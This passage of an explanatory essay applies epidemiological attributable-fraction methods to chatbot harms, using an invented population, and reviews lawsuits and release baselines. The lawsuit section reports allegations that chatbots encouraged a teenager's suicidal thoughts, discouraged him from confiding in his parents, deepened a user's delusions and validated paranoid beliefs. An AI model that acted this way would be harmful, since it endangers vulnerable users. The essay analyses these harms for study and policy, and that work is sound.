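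Hanley uses an example with the same proportions in *A heuristic approach to the formulas for population attributable fraction* and calls the result a "fraction of a fraction". Miettinen's version makes it obvious that the chatbot cannot account for more cases than it was involved in. It also shows how far gross harm can exceed the attributable share. A newspaper could truthfully report that half the victims had used the chatbot, but that is three times the fraction either formula gives.

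Levin's formula requires the share of the population that uses the chatbot, which an ordinary survey can estimate, while Miettinen's requires the share of victims who used it, so someone has to ask the victims or their families. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers tend to use Levin's formula even where Miettinen's would be more accurate, because published figures for the whole population are easier to find.

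### When users differ from everyone else

Both formulas require a risk ratio that measures a causal effect. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* shows why with the example of heart disease risk "attributable to doctor visits". People who see doctors frequently have more heart disease, so the formulas would attribute a share of cases to the visits, but closing doctors' offices would not prevent those cases. A fraction for chatbots and depression could mislead in the same way.

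Researchers usually adjust the risk ratio for confounding, for example by comparing users with non-users who were equally lonely beforehand. An adjusted ratio works in Miettinen's formula but can give a wrong answer in Levin's. Ferguson and colleagues show this with a hypothetical population in which inactive people are more likely to have high blood pressure, and more likely to fall ill whether or not they have it. High blood pressure multiplies the risk of illness by 1.5 in active and inactive people alike. 15% of the population falls ill, and 12% would if nobody had high blood pressure, so the true fraction of illness attributable to high blood pressure is 20%.

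In this population, 45% of people have high blood pressure, and Levin's formula attributes 18.4% of cases to it. This is too low because the formula assumes that, without high blood pressure, these people would have the same risk as everyone else. Many of them are inactive, so their risk would still be higher. Miettinen's formula gives the correct share, 20%, by multiplying the 60% of cases that occur in people with high blood pressure by the third of those cases that would not have occurred without it. If chatbot users are lonelier than other people, Levin's formula will underestimate the chatbot's share of harm for the same reason.

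Ferguson and colleagues say that this error is usually small compared with others, such as inconsistent definitions of the exposure. Using an unadjusted ratio in Levin's formula is a more serious mistake because it can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose chatbot users are younger and healthier than non-users. They might have fewer cases of an illness even if the chatbot raised the risk for every one of them, and the estimate would then wrongly imply that the chatbot prevents illness.

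When an exposure affects some people more than others, Miettinen's formula requires the risk ratio among the people who are actually exposed. In another version of the blood-pressure example, high blood pressure triples the risk for inactive people but still multiplies it by 1.5 for active people. Giving the whole population high blood pressure would double the average risk, and using that ratio of 2 in the formula gives a fraction of 34.6%. The ratio among people who actually have high blood pressure is 2.25, which gives the correct fraction of 38.5%. Trials that recruit from the general adult population may therefore supply the wrong ratio.

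Heavy and light users may also face different risks. In Hanley's example, half the population has low exposure, 30% has moderate exposure with a risk ratio of 1.4, and 20% has high exposure with a ratio of 1.7. For every case expected if everyone had low exposure, the moderate group adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 cases and the high group adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The fraction of cases attributable to higher exposure is therefore 0.26/1.26, or 20.6%. Applying Levin's formula to each group separately and adding the results gives 23.0%, which is too high because each calculation leaves the other group's extra cases out of the total. Hanley found this error in one published report and three unpublished manuscripts.

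### Replacing the chatbot with its substitutes

In both formulas, E is the number of cases that would occur if chatbot users had used neither the chatbot nor a substitute. Mansournia and Altman list the related assumption that removing the exposure leaves other risk factors unchanged. They doubt that this always holds for smoking, since people who quit may also drink less. The assumption is much harder to defend for chatbots, because many people who lost access would take the same question to a search engine or a forum.

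Public health researchers also face this problem. *Creating accountability for public health impacts of commercial products and services* asks of any harmful product, "increased relative to what?", and suggests working out what its customers would do if they could not buy it. The same question applies to estimates of benefit. Population Services International, a charity that distributes health products, uses a substitution rate, the proportion of its products that may only replace what people would have got from another supplier. According to *Modeling health impact of global health programs implemented by Population Services International*, a higher substitution rate means a smaller estimated benefit.

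A more general measure, the potential impact fraction, can include substitutes. It compares the cases under the present pattern of exposure with the cases under any other pattern. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives a version for exposures that come in categories, which amounts to

potential impact fraction = [Σ RR(x)P(x) − Σ RR(x)P′(x)] / Σ RR(x)P(x).

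Here x stands for each kind or level of exposure, P(x) is the share of people who have it now, and P′(x) is the share who would have it after the change.

Epidemiologists generally choose a P′ that is better than the present. In *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, P′ is the exposure pattern with the lowest possible risk, which for most exposures means no exposure. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding* lists four alternatives proposed by Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, each a minimum of some kind, such as the lowest risk that any population has achieved. But the formula also works if P′ is worse than the present, as it might be if people left a chatbot for something more dangerous.

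For the chatbot, the first sum is 1 + p(RR_c − 1), where RR_c is the chatbot's risk ratio. If the chatbot disappeared, non-users would carry on as before and users would divide among the substitutes. Let R̄ be the average of the substitutes' risk ratios, weighted by their diversion shares, with using nothing counted as a substitute whose ratio is 1. The second sum is then (1 − p) + pR̄. Subtracting it from the first leaves p(RR_c − R̄), so the chatbot's share of harm is

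p(RR_c − R̄) / [1 + p(RR_c − 1)].

If every user would otherwise use nothing, R̄ is 1 and this becomes Levin's formula. The matching change to Miettinen's gives p_c(RR_c − R̄)/RR_c.

In the invented population, suppose that search has a risk ratio of 1.2 compared with using nothing, and that a harmful forum has a ratio of 2.0. If half the users would go to search, 20% to the forum and 30% to nothing, the average is

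R̄ = 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.3.

The chatbot's users had 600 cases and would have had 520 without it, so the chatbot adds 80. The table shows this result and three others.

| What users would do without the chatbot | Average risk ratio (R̄) | Users' cases without the chatbot | Cases the chatbot adds | Share of all 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use nothing | 1.00 | 400 | 200 | 16.7% |
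| 50% search, 20% forum, 30% nothing | 1.30 | 520 | 80 | 6.7% |
| 50% search, 40% forum, 10% nothing | 1.50 | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% search, 60% forum, 10% nothing | 1.66 | 664 | −64 | −5.3% |

Allowing for substitutes cuts the standard answer by more than half in the second row and makes it negative in the last. The chatbot's total falls by 40 cases for each additional 10% of users who would otherwise use the forum rather than nothing. Those 40 cases are half the estimate in the second row.

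Even when the share is negative, wider use of the chatbot can increase harm. In the last row, the chatbot protects its present users, most of whom would otherwise use the forum. But if the 600,000 people who use nothing started using it, their cases would rise from 600 to 900. Mansournia and Altman define a preventable fraction as the share of cases that would be prevented if the whole population were exposed. Here that fraction is −25%, because universal use would add 300 cases to the present 1,200.

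The weighted average also assumes that users who would go to the forum are no more vulnerable than the rest. If the most vulnerable users would go there, the forum should count for more than its diversion share. One solution is to calculate a fraction for each type of user and then average them, but Hanley warns that the average must weight each group by its number of cases, not its number of people.

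For example, suppose that vulnerable teenagers make up 5% of the population and 200 of the 1,200 cases, and that the chatbot accounts for 30% of the cases among them and 2% among everyone else. The chatbot adds 60 cases among the teenagers and 20 among the others, or 6.7% of the total. Weighting the two shares by population instead of by cases would wrongly give 3.4%. Even the correct average doesn't show that three-quarters of the added harm falls on 5% of the population.

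### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Attributable fractions usually add up to more than 100%, although people often expect them to add up to the whole. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that this happens because most cases need several causes at once, and removing any one of them would have prevented the harm.

Suppose that 100 people die of overdoses. Of these, 60 die from the combination of a chatbot's wrong dose and alcohol, and would have survived either one alone. Another 20 die from the wrong dose alone, and 20 from alcohol alone. Removing the chatbot's error would have saved 80 people, and so would removing the alcohol, so each cause has an attributable fraction of 80%. The two fractions sum to 160% because the 60 deaths that required both causes are counted under each, but removing both causes would save only 100 people.

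Substitutes can produce the opposite result. The chatbot, reference website and forum that all gave the same wrong dose each have a fraction of zero, but their joint fraction, calculated with all three removed at once, is 100%. Mansournia and Altman say that the fraction for several exposures together should be less than the sum of their separate fractions, which is true of the drink and the wrong dose but false for these three sources.

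Some researchers still want to divide harm into shares that add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes doing this by weighting different combinations of causes. In the overdose example, there could be one share for the chatbot alone, one for drink alone and one for the two together. Levine is sceptical of dividing up causes at all, and cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's view that such divisions reveal nothing about how causes work or what an intervention would achieve. A separate share for the combination at least avoids having to decide whether the 60 shared deaths belong to the chatbot or to drink.

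Levine also describes a mistake about what remains after the known fractions. Some writers took an attributable fraction of about 25% for the main risk factors for breast cancer to mean that the other 75% was unexplained. But the cases left over when one cause is removed may still have involved it. (Whether a particular case counts as caused by an exposure is a separate problem, and the fraction usually understates the number of cases in which the exposure played a part.)

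### What a ban would achieve

If a chatbot's attributable fraction is 6.7%, banning it would not necessarily prevent 6.7% of cases. Levine argues that we can infer nothing about prevention from such a fraction until someone can name an intervention that would lower the risk without changing anything else. Her main example is obesity. Persuading people to eat less and exercise more would affect death rates very differently from giving them liposuction, even if both reduced obesity by the same amount. A ban on chatbots, an age limit and a change to how they answer would also have different effects on users.

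Evaluators can use the potential impact fraction to model a specific policy if they know how people would respond to it. Suppose a ban makes 60% of users switch to the substitutes in the second row of the table, while the other 40% find a way to keep using the chatbot. The ban then prevents 48 of the 80 cases the chatbot adds each year. If the 40% instead download an unfiltered model with a risk ratio of 2.0 and run it at home, the users' cases rise from 600 to 632, so the ban increases harm overall.

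The harm prevented also depends on whether a policy removes one product or all products of that kind. *Creating accountability* suggests that people might hardly change their behaviour if one company closed while its competitors stayed open, but could not switch to a similar product if the whole category vanished. Suppose one company owns the chatbot in the example, and nine in ten of its users would move to a rival's chatbot with the same risks. If the remaining tenth would divide among the substitutes as in the second row, withdrawing the product prevents 8 cases instead of 80.

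Timing can widen the gap between the harm a chatbot has caused and the harm that closing it now would prevent. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study, distinguishes attributable burden from avoidable burden. Attributable burden is the present disease that a different past exposure would have prevented, and avoidable burden is the future disease that a change in exposure now could prevent. If a chatbot persuaded someone two years ago to stop speaking to a brother, closing it today may not repair the relationship.

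### How use and definitions change the share

The share also depends on how many people use the chatbot, even if the risk to each user stays the same. With a risk ratio of 1.5 and no substitutes, Levin's formula gives 4.8% when 10% of the population uses it, 16.7% when 40% do and 28.6% when 80% do. A share calculated for one country or year may therefore be badly wrong for another, particularly while use is growing.

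For the same reason, ranking products by their fractions is a poor way to find the most dangerous one. If 80% of people use a general assistant with a risk ratio of 1.1, and 2% use a companion app with a ratio of 4, the assistant's fraction is 7.4% and the app's is 5.7%. At a base risk of 0.1%, however, the assistant adds one case for every 10,000 users and the app adds 30, which is the more relevant comparison for a parent choosing between them.

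Researchers can also raise the fraction by defining the exposure more broadly. In Levine's extreme example, treating being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer would give a fraction of 100% and explain nothing. In Hanley's example with three exposure levels, the fraction is 8.7% if only the most exposed fifth of people count as exposed and everyone else serves as the comparison group. Counting the moderately exposed as well raises it to 20.6%, even though the exposed group then has a lower average risk. A study that counts everyone who has ever opened a chatbot as exposed may therefore report a larger share of harm than a study that counts only people who talk to one for hours every night, while finding a weaker average effect per person.

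### Published estimates

Nobody has published a population attributable fraction for chatbots. One obstacle is that researchers have not agreed on which outcome to count. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychiatrist John Torous notes that they have no list of the harms chatbots cause and no standard methods for measuring them. Many have concentrated on suicide, and he would like them to study less extreme harms too.

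Researchers have made more progress with social media. Hoertel, Olfson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of excessive social media use on adolescent depression and its consequences*, built a computer simulation to represent 18.6 million French people born between 1990 and 2012. It gives each teenager a risk of depressive symptoms based on published associations with factors such as childhood abuse, inactivity and time on social media. In the simulation, the real pattern of social media use produced 590,000 more cases than if social media had never existed, or 26.2% of the total.

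This is effectively an attributable fraction, with the usual weaknesses. Most of the evidence behind it is observational, and Hoertel and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't establish causation. The model reproduces the recent rise in depression well, but a model built around anything else that became common in the same years might do so too. The comparison also removes the effect of social media without putting any other risk in its place, which assumes that teenagers would do nothing harmful with the free time.

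In another of their scenarios, which does include a substitute, teenagers who use social media for at least an hour a day replace 30 minutes of it with exercise, and the number of cases falls by 12.9%. Hoertel and colleagues chose exercise because it protects against depression. The scenario is useful for planning a sports programme, but many teenagers without their phones would probably watch television or play video games, and the reduction might be smaller.

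*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) provides stronger evidence of causation. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006, so the researchers compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival raised the share of students who reported severe depression in the past year by 2.96 percentage points. That share rose by about 12.15 points between 2000 and 2019. By a rough calculation that relies on strong assumptions, Facebook explains about 24% of that increase.

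That 24% is a share of the rise in depression, not of all depression, so it can't be compared with the French 26.2%. Braghieri and colleagues also converted their results to the scale of a standard questionnaire. On that scale, Facebook's effect was equivalent to raising the share of students who were depressed from 25% to 27%. Facebook would then account for 2 of every 27 cases, or about 7%.

Unlike the simulation, their comparison already allows for substitutes, because students without Facebook spent their evenings doing whatever students did at the time. It also includes effects on students who never joined but whose friends did. However, Braghieri and colleagues point out that Facebook then had very few close substitutes. A student who lost access to one social network today could open another within a minute, so removing Facebook now could have a much smaller effect than introducing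 it did.

The blog post *Small correlations can drive large increases in teen depression* (Said, 2022) gives a much larger estimate. Said calculates that the correlation of −0.17 between social media use and wellbeing among teenage girls is enough to explain the whole 52% rise in depression since 2005. Some researchers had dismissed correlations of this size as too small to matter.

The reasoning depends on depression having a threshold. Suppose that girls' depression scores follow a bell curve and 10% of girls score above the cut-off. If something raises every girl's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, which few of them would notice, about 14% will be above the cut-off. That is 40% more cases, and the cause has an attributable fraction of nearly 30%. In the French simulation, social media likewise explained only 4% of the variation in depression but about a quarter of the cases.

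Said is therefore right that a weak correlation can coexist with a large share of harm. But the calculation gives that share only if the whole correlation comes from social media making girls unhappy. If unhappiness also leads girls to spend more time online, social media did not cause part of the 52%, and we can't work out how much from the correlation alone.

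## Whether the chatbot caused one particular person's harm

Suppose a woman in the invented population used the chatbot, came to harm and sues the company. Chatbot users had 600 cases of harm, and would have had 80 fewer if they had gone to their substitutes, which puts the probability that the chatbot caused her harm at about 80/600, or 13%. This is a better estimate for her than the chatbot's 6.7% share of all 1,200 cases, because half of those cases are among people who never used it.

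Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction among the exposed. It depends only on the risk ratio:

excess fraction = (RR − 1)/RR.

Users have a risk of 0.15% with the chatbot and would have had a risk of 0.13% with their substitutes, which gives a ratio of 1.15 and an excess fraction of 13%. The probability that the chatbot harmed this particular woman could be much higher than 13%.

### Harm that comes early

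Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish excess cases from aetiologic cases. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. An aetiologic case is any case that the exposure helped to cause, even if it only brought the case forward. Every excess case is also aetiologic, but the death of the man with the sedative was aetiologic without being excess, because the chatbot's answer caused it and he would have died by the end of the evening anyway.

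Greenland and Robins illustrate the difference with soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. If the radiation caused leukaemia in six men and did not affect the others, the aetiologic fraction is also 25%. But the radiation might instead have brought on every case five years early. Without it, the six men who fell ill in the last five years would still have been healthy when the study ended, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later than they did. The radiation would then have harmed all 24 men, and the aetiologic fraction would be 100%.

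Both versions produce exactly the same data, so a larger study would not help researchers tell them apart. They would need to know how radiation causes leukaemia. The gap between the aetiologic fraction and the excess fraction also tends to widen the longer researchers follow people. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed all of them, so its aetiologic fraction for death is 100%, but after 120 years its excess fraction is zero because everyone born in 1860 would have died by then anyway.

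Chatbots could plausibly bring harm forward in this way. If someone with a worsening illness has a breakdown in March that would otherwise have come in September, a study that counts breakdowns per year finds no added case, although the person lost six months of health. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the lost time directly when timing matters. Researchers can estimate the average loss for a group if they have a good comparison group, but they can't work out how much time one person lost without strong assumptions about how the harm develops.

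### The rule that the risk must double

A civil plaintiff generally has to show that causation is more likely than not. At a risk ratio of 2, half the cases among exposed people are excess cases, so American courts have often treated a ratio above 2 as the threshold. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a swine flu vaccine and the nerve disorder Guillain–Barré syndrome, a federal court in California held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, "there is a greater than 50% chance" that it caused a given patient's illness. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a post on the legal blog Tortini, quotes this passage. Tortini also cites a 2009 federal appeals ruling that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk.

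The woman suing over the chatbot would lose under this rule, because her ratio is only 1.15. The other 599 users who came to harm would lose too, even though the chatbot added 80 cases.

Causation can be likely even when the ratio is 2 or less. Greenland and Robins imagine an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. On their assumptions, the death rate among exposed people is always exactly double that among unexposed people. The exposure shortened every life, yet no claimant meets a threshold that requires a ratio above 2. Counting deaths instead of comparing rates makes the claims look even weaker. By the time 63% of people would have died without the exposure, 86% have died with it, so only 27% of the deaths among exposed people count as excess.

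The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, accepts that the doubling rule can fail when an exposure brings disease forward. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this, arguing that researchers can calculate risks separately for different periods after exposure. Doing so would reveal an effect concentrated in the first few months, which a study averaged over ten years might miss. It would not help the people whose lives were halved, because their rate ratio is 2 in every period. Tortini's argument about the burden of proof is better. A plaintiff who says her case is unlike the average must produce evidence, and a court may fairly rule against her if she can't. But her failure to prove causation does not make 13% the right estimate of its probability.

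A ratio above 2 can also mislead, because it may be confounded or the plaintiff may be unlike the people in the study. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, the probability that an exposure contributed to one person's illness equals the aetiologic fraction if that person is a random draw from the population studied, which people who sue seldom are. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, defends a version of the rule that includes this limit. Under that version, a ratio above 2 means the probability is over 50% if nothing suggests the plaintiff is atypical, and a ratio below 2 is not enough by itself to decide whether the exposure caused the illness.

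### How far the data can narrow the answer

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out exactly how much the data can establish. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that someone who was exposed and came to harm would have escaped the harm without the exposure. For the woman, it is the probability that Y(substitute) is 0, given that she used the chatbot and Y(chatbot) is 1. (It therefore leaves out harm that the chatbot only brought forward within the study period.)

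Let p₁ be the risk with the chatbot and p₀ the risk with the substitutes. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity, PN, lies within these limits:

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁.

With p₁ at 0.15% and p₀ at 0.13%, the lower bound is 0.02/0.15, or 13%, the same as the excess fraction. The upper bound is 0.15/0.15, or 100%, because the harm is rare. The chatbot can only have caused a person's harm if that person would have been safe with the substitute, and 99.87% of users would have been, far more than the 0.15% who were harmed. The upper bound is lower for common harms. If 80% of people came to harm with a product and 60% would have done so without it, only 40% would have been safe without it, so the product caused between a quarter and half of the cases.

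The lower bound is also 1 − 1/RR, so a ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above 50% when there is no confounding. Tian and Pearl therefore call the courts' practice a conservative reading of "more probable than not". This guarantee applies to the average exposed person who came to harm. A ratio of 1.15 doesn't establish whether the probability is above 50%.

### Eighty added cases

The bounds are far apart because 80 is a net figure. It is the number of users who came to harm because of the chatbot, minus the number who escaped harm because of it. Each row below is consistent with 600 cases of harm with the chatbot and 520 if the same users had used their substitutes instead.

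| Harmed either way | Harmed only with the chatbot | Harmed only with the substitute | Cases the chatbot adds | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 13% |
| 400 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 33% |
| 200 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 67% |
| 0 | 600 | 520 | 80 | 100% |

Every row has 600 cases of gross harm and 80 of marginal harm, but the woman's claim is weak in the first row and certain in the last. Even a perfect randomised trial could not show which row is correct. For the same reason, a trial of a medical treatment can measure its net benefit but not how many patients it saved and how many it killed.

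In the second row, the chatbot causes 200 cases of harm and prevents 120 others, all in different people. The 200 people harmed would have been safe with a substitute, and the 120 who were protected probably don't know they were ever in danger. A regulator may weigh one group against the other, but if one of the 200 sues, the chatbot's having protected somebody else is not a defense.

The split also affects a scheme that Greenland and Robins attribute to Senator Orrin Hatch, under which every exposed victim would receive the attributable fraction of full compensation. Each of the 600 users would get 13% of a full award, and the company would pay the equivalent of 80 full awards. The total matches the marginal harm, and the company would at least have a reason to reduce that harm. But in the second row, the 200 people whom the chatbot harmed would recover only 13% of their losses, and the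 rest of the money would go to 400 people who would have come to harm anyway.

If we also assume that the chatbot never prevents a case, only the first row is possible, and the bounds narrow to a single probability of 13%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It may be reasonable for a poison, but it is implausible for a chatbot, which may talk one user out of a dangerous plan and encourage another. It is even less plausible when some of the substitutes are dangerous themselves.

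The invented population is a counterexample. Without the chatbot, half of the 400,000 users would have used search, 30% would have used nothing and 20% would have used a harmful forum. If all three groups face the same risk with the chatbot, their cases divide as follows.

| What users would do without the chatbot | Cases with the chatbot | Cases without it | Lower bound on the probability of necessity |
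|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 300 | 240 | 20% |
| Use nothing | 180 | 120 | 33% |
| Go to the forum | 120 | 160 | 0% |

The chatbot must have prevented at least 40 cases among the people who would have gone to the forum. It must also have caused at least 60 in each of the other two groups, or 120 in all, which raises the lower bound for all users from 13% to 20%. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses this kind of information about people's characteristics to derive narrower bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to cases where researchers know only some of the causal relationships.

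For the woman, the lower bound is 33% if she would have asked nobody and zero if she would have gone to the forum. This gives her a strong reason to tell the court that she would have asked nobody, and the company a strong reason to bring up the forum.

### When records of real use change the verdict

Tian and Pearl show that combining a trial with records of what people chose to do can sometimes settle whether an exposure caused a particular person's harm. They imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who took a drug to relieve his symptoms. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients given the drug died, against 1.4% of those not given it. The manufacturer points out that the excess fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 0.2% of those who took the drug died, against 2.8% of those who avoided it.

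The drug looks safer in the second set of figures, but together the two sets prove Mr A's case. In a group of 2,000 patients, half of whom choose the drug, the trial implies that 28 would die if nobody took it. The 1,000 who avoided the drug account for all 28 of those deaths, so none of the 1,000 who chose it would have died without it. Two of them did die, so the drug killed both, and the probability of necessity is 100%. The trial alone could not show that terminally ill patients were avoiding the drug.

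Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and small errors in either set would invalidate the result. The example is still relevant to chatbots, because people who choose to confide in one may have a very different risk from people researchers assign to use one. The method needs a trial and usage records from the same population. For an outcome as rare as suicide, the trial would have to be enormous.

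### The lawsuits over suicides

The families now suing chatbot companies have no risk ratio of this kind. They rely mainly on transcripts and on how the person's life changed after the conversations began.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app's chatbots, which posed as real people and romantic partners, and that his mental health had declined after he started using it in 2023. One could reply to this before-and-after argument that a boy who was becoming unwell for some other reason might have turned to the app more and more.

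The company's main argument for dismissal was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the death. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others brought by teenagers' families, so her case is unlikely to produce a finding on causation.

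In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is ongoing, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, failure to warn and strict liability for a defective design, according to MLex's case summary, *Matthew and Maria Raine*. The design claim rests partly on the argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

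In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product, that he had looked for information elsewhere, including on another AI service, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, which it said violated its terms of use.

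These replies address different allegations. If Adam could have found the same information on a website, his death is less likely to have depended on getting it from ChatGPT. But that does much less to answer the claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his parents, which a website would not have done. His earlier suicidal thoughts show that his risk was already high, but the chatbot may have raised it further, and it may affect vulnerable users most. The argument about misuse concerns who should bear responsibility, and his death could have depended on ChatGPT even if he broke every one of its terms.

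OpenAI could also argue that suicide is an intervening act. American courts have traditionally treated a person's decision to end their life as breaking the chain of legal causation, except in some cases, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. Partly to answer this argument, the Raines allege that ChatGPT shaped their son's decision over months.

At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with other suits against OpenAI, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases were still at an organisational stage on 4 August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither order decided whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

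Some plaintiffs make prior illness part of their own case. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He needs to show only that he would have been less ill without the chatbot, not that he would have been well. An excess fraction that counts people only as ill or well would miss this kind of worsening in someone who was already ill.

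A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that his ruling concerned its overlap with the state cases. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence could succeed even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT.

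State governments may be able to avoid much of this argument, because a state that sues over unlawful business practices does not usually have to prove that the product caused one particular person's death. Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these suits with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

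## Which baseline to compare with

A company deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to restrict one, has to describe what the world would be like for everyone without it, while a court has to decide what one person would have done without a chatbot. The description of that world is the baseline, and it determines which substitutes users have. Most of a chatbot's users would probably switch to a rival if the baseline is today's world with only that product missing, but none of them could if the baseline is the world of 2021.

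### Five baselines for one chatbot

The chatbot in the invented population has 400,000 users, 600 of whom come to harm each year. The table compares it with five baselines. The figures are based on the assumptions that AI summaries at the top of search results raise the risk ratio of search from 1.2 to 1.3, that nine in ten users would move to an equally risky rival if one existed, and that the company's previous model had a risk ratio of 1.6.

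| Baseline | Users' cases under the baseline | Cases the chatbot adds | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source at all | 400 | 200 | Whether someone with nowhere else to turn should use the chatbot |
| The web before language models | 520 | 80 | Whether to build the technology |
| Today's web, with AI summaries but no chatbots | 540 | 60 | Whether to withdraw all chatbots now |
| Today's web and rival chatbots | 594 | 6 | Whether to release or withdraw this one product |
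| The company's previous model | 640 | −40 | Whether to replace the old model with the new one |

All five figures can be correct. The company can truthfully say its new model prevents 40 cases a year, and a critic can be equally truthful in saying it adds 80. Mistakes arise when someone uses a figure calculated for one decision to settle another. The 40 prevented cases are a good reason to replace the old model, but they are irrelevant to whether people are better off with chatbots than without them.

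The web before language models is the natural baseline for deciding whether to build them, but evaluators can no longer observe it. They can easily study today's web, but AI has already changed it, so people in an internet-only control group may read AI answers too.

For a decision about one safeguard, the baseline is the same model without that safeguard. Suppose a new way of responding to users in crisis would prevent 30 of the 600 cases if everyone stayed. If a tenth of users find it annoying and leave for a rival with a risk ratio of 2.0, the remaining 360,000 have 513 cases and the 40,000 who left have 80. The total is 593, so the safeguard prevents only 7 cases. An evaluator who looked only at the company's own users would miss the 80 cases among those who left.

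*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists human performance as another possible baseline. The *Science* study of sycophancy used a human baseline, comparing chatbots' answers with those of Reddit commenters.

### A baseline that moves

Suppose a company compares each new model with the one before, and releases it if it adds no more than 15% to the existing harm. The first release raises the harm from 100 cases a year to 110, which is within the limit. The company compares the second release with 110, and that one brings the total to 121. Three more releases of the same relative size bring it to 133, 146 and finally 161:

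1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.61.

Each release causes 10% more harm than the one before, and together they increase harm by 61%. If the company had kept the original 100 cases as its baseline, it would have rejected the second release, which would have brought the total increase to 21%.

Smaller steps are even easier to approve. Ten releases that each add 4.9% reach the same total, but each looks half as serious. Competition has a similar effect. If four companies each release two models a year, and every release adds 3% to the total, harm grows by 27% a year without any company doing anything that looks alarming.

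Most published work on this problem concerns catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, compared its members' published frameworks for managing such risks. It distinguished static standards, which a company sets once and never adjusts, from marginal assessments, which count only what a model adds to the risks already present. The Forum warned that marginal assessments could lead to "risk creep", in which small increases in risk, each below a threshold, add up to a large increase.

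The Forum also objected that static standards could hold back a careful developer while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that they ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI. The first objection is partly commercial, since the Forum's members are the developers. The second is a real problem for measurement. If a more dangerous sedative became popular in 2025, an evaluator who compared today's overdoses with those of 2021 would attribute some of the deaths it caused to chatbots. The evaluator can avoid this by updating everything in the baseline except the AI, but must then estimate that baseline because it can't be observed.

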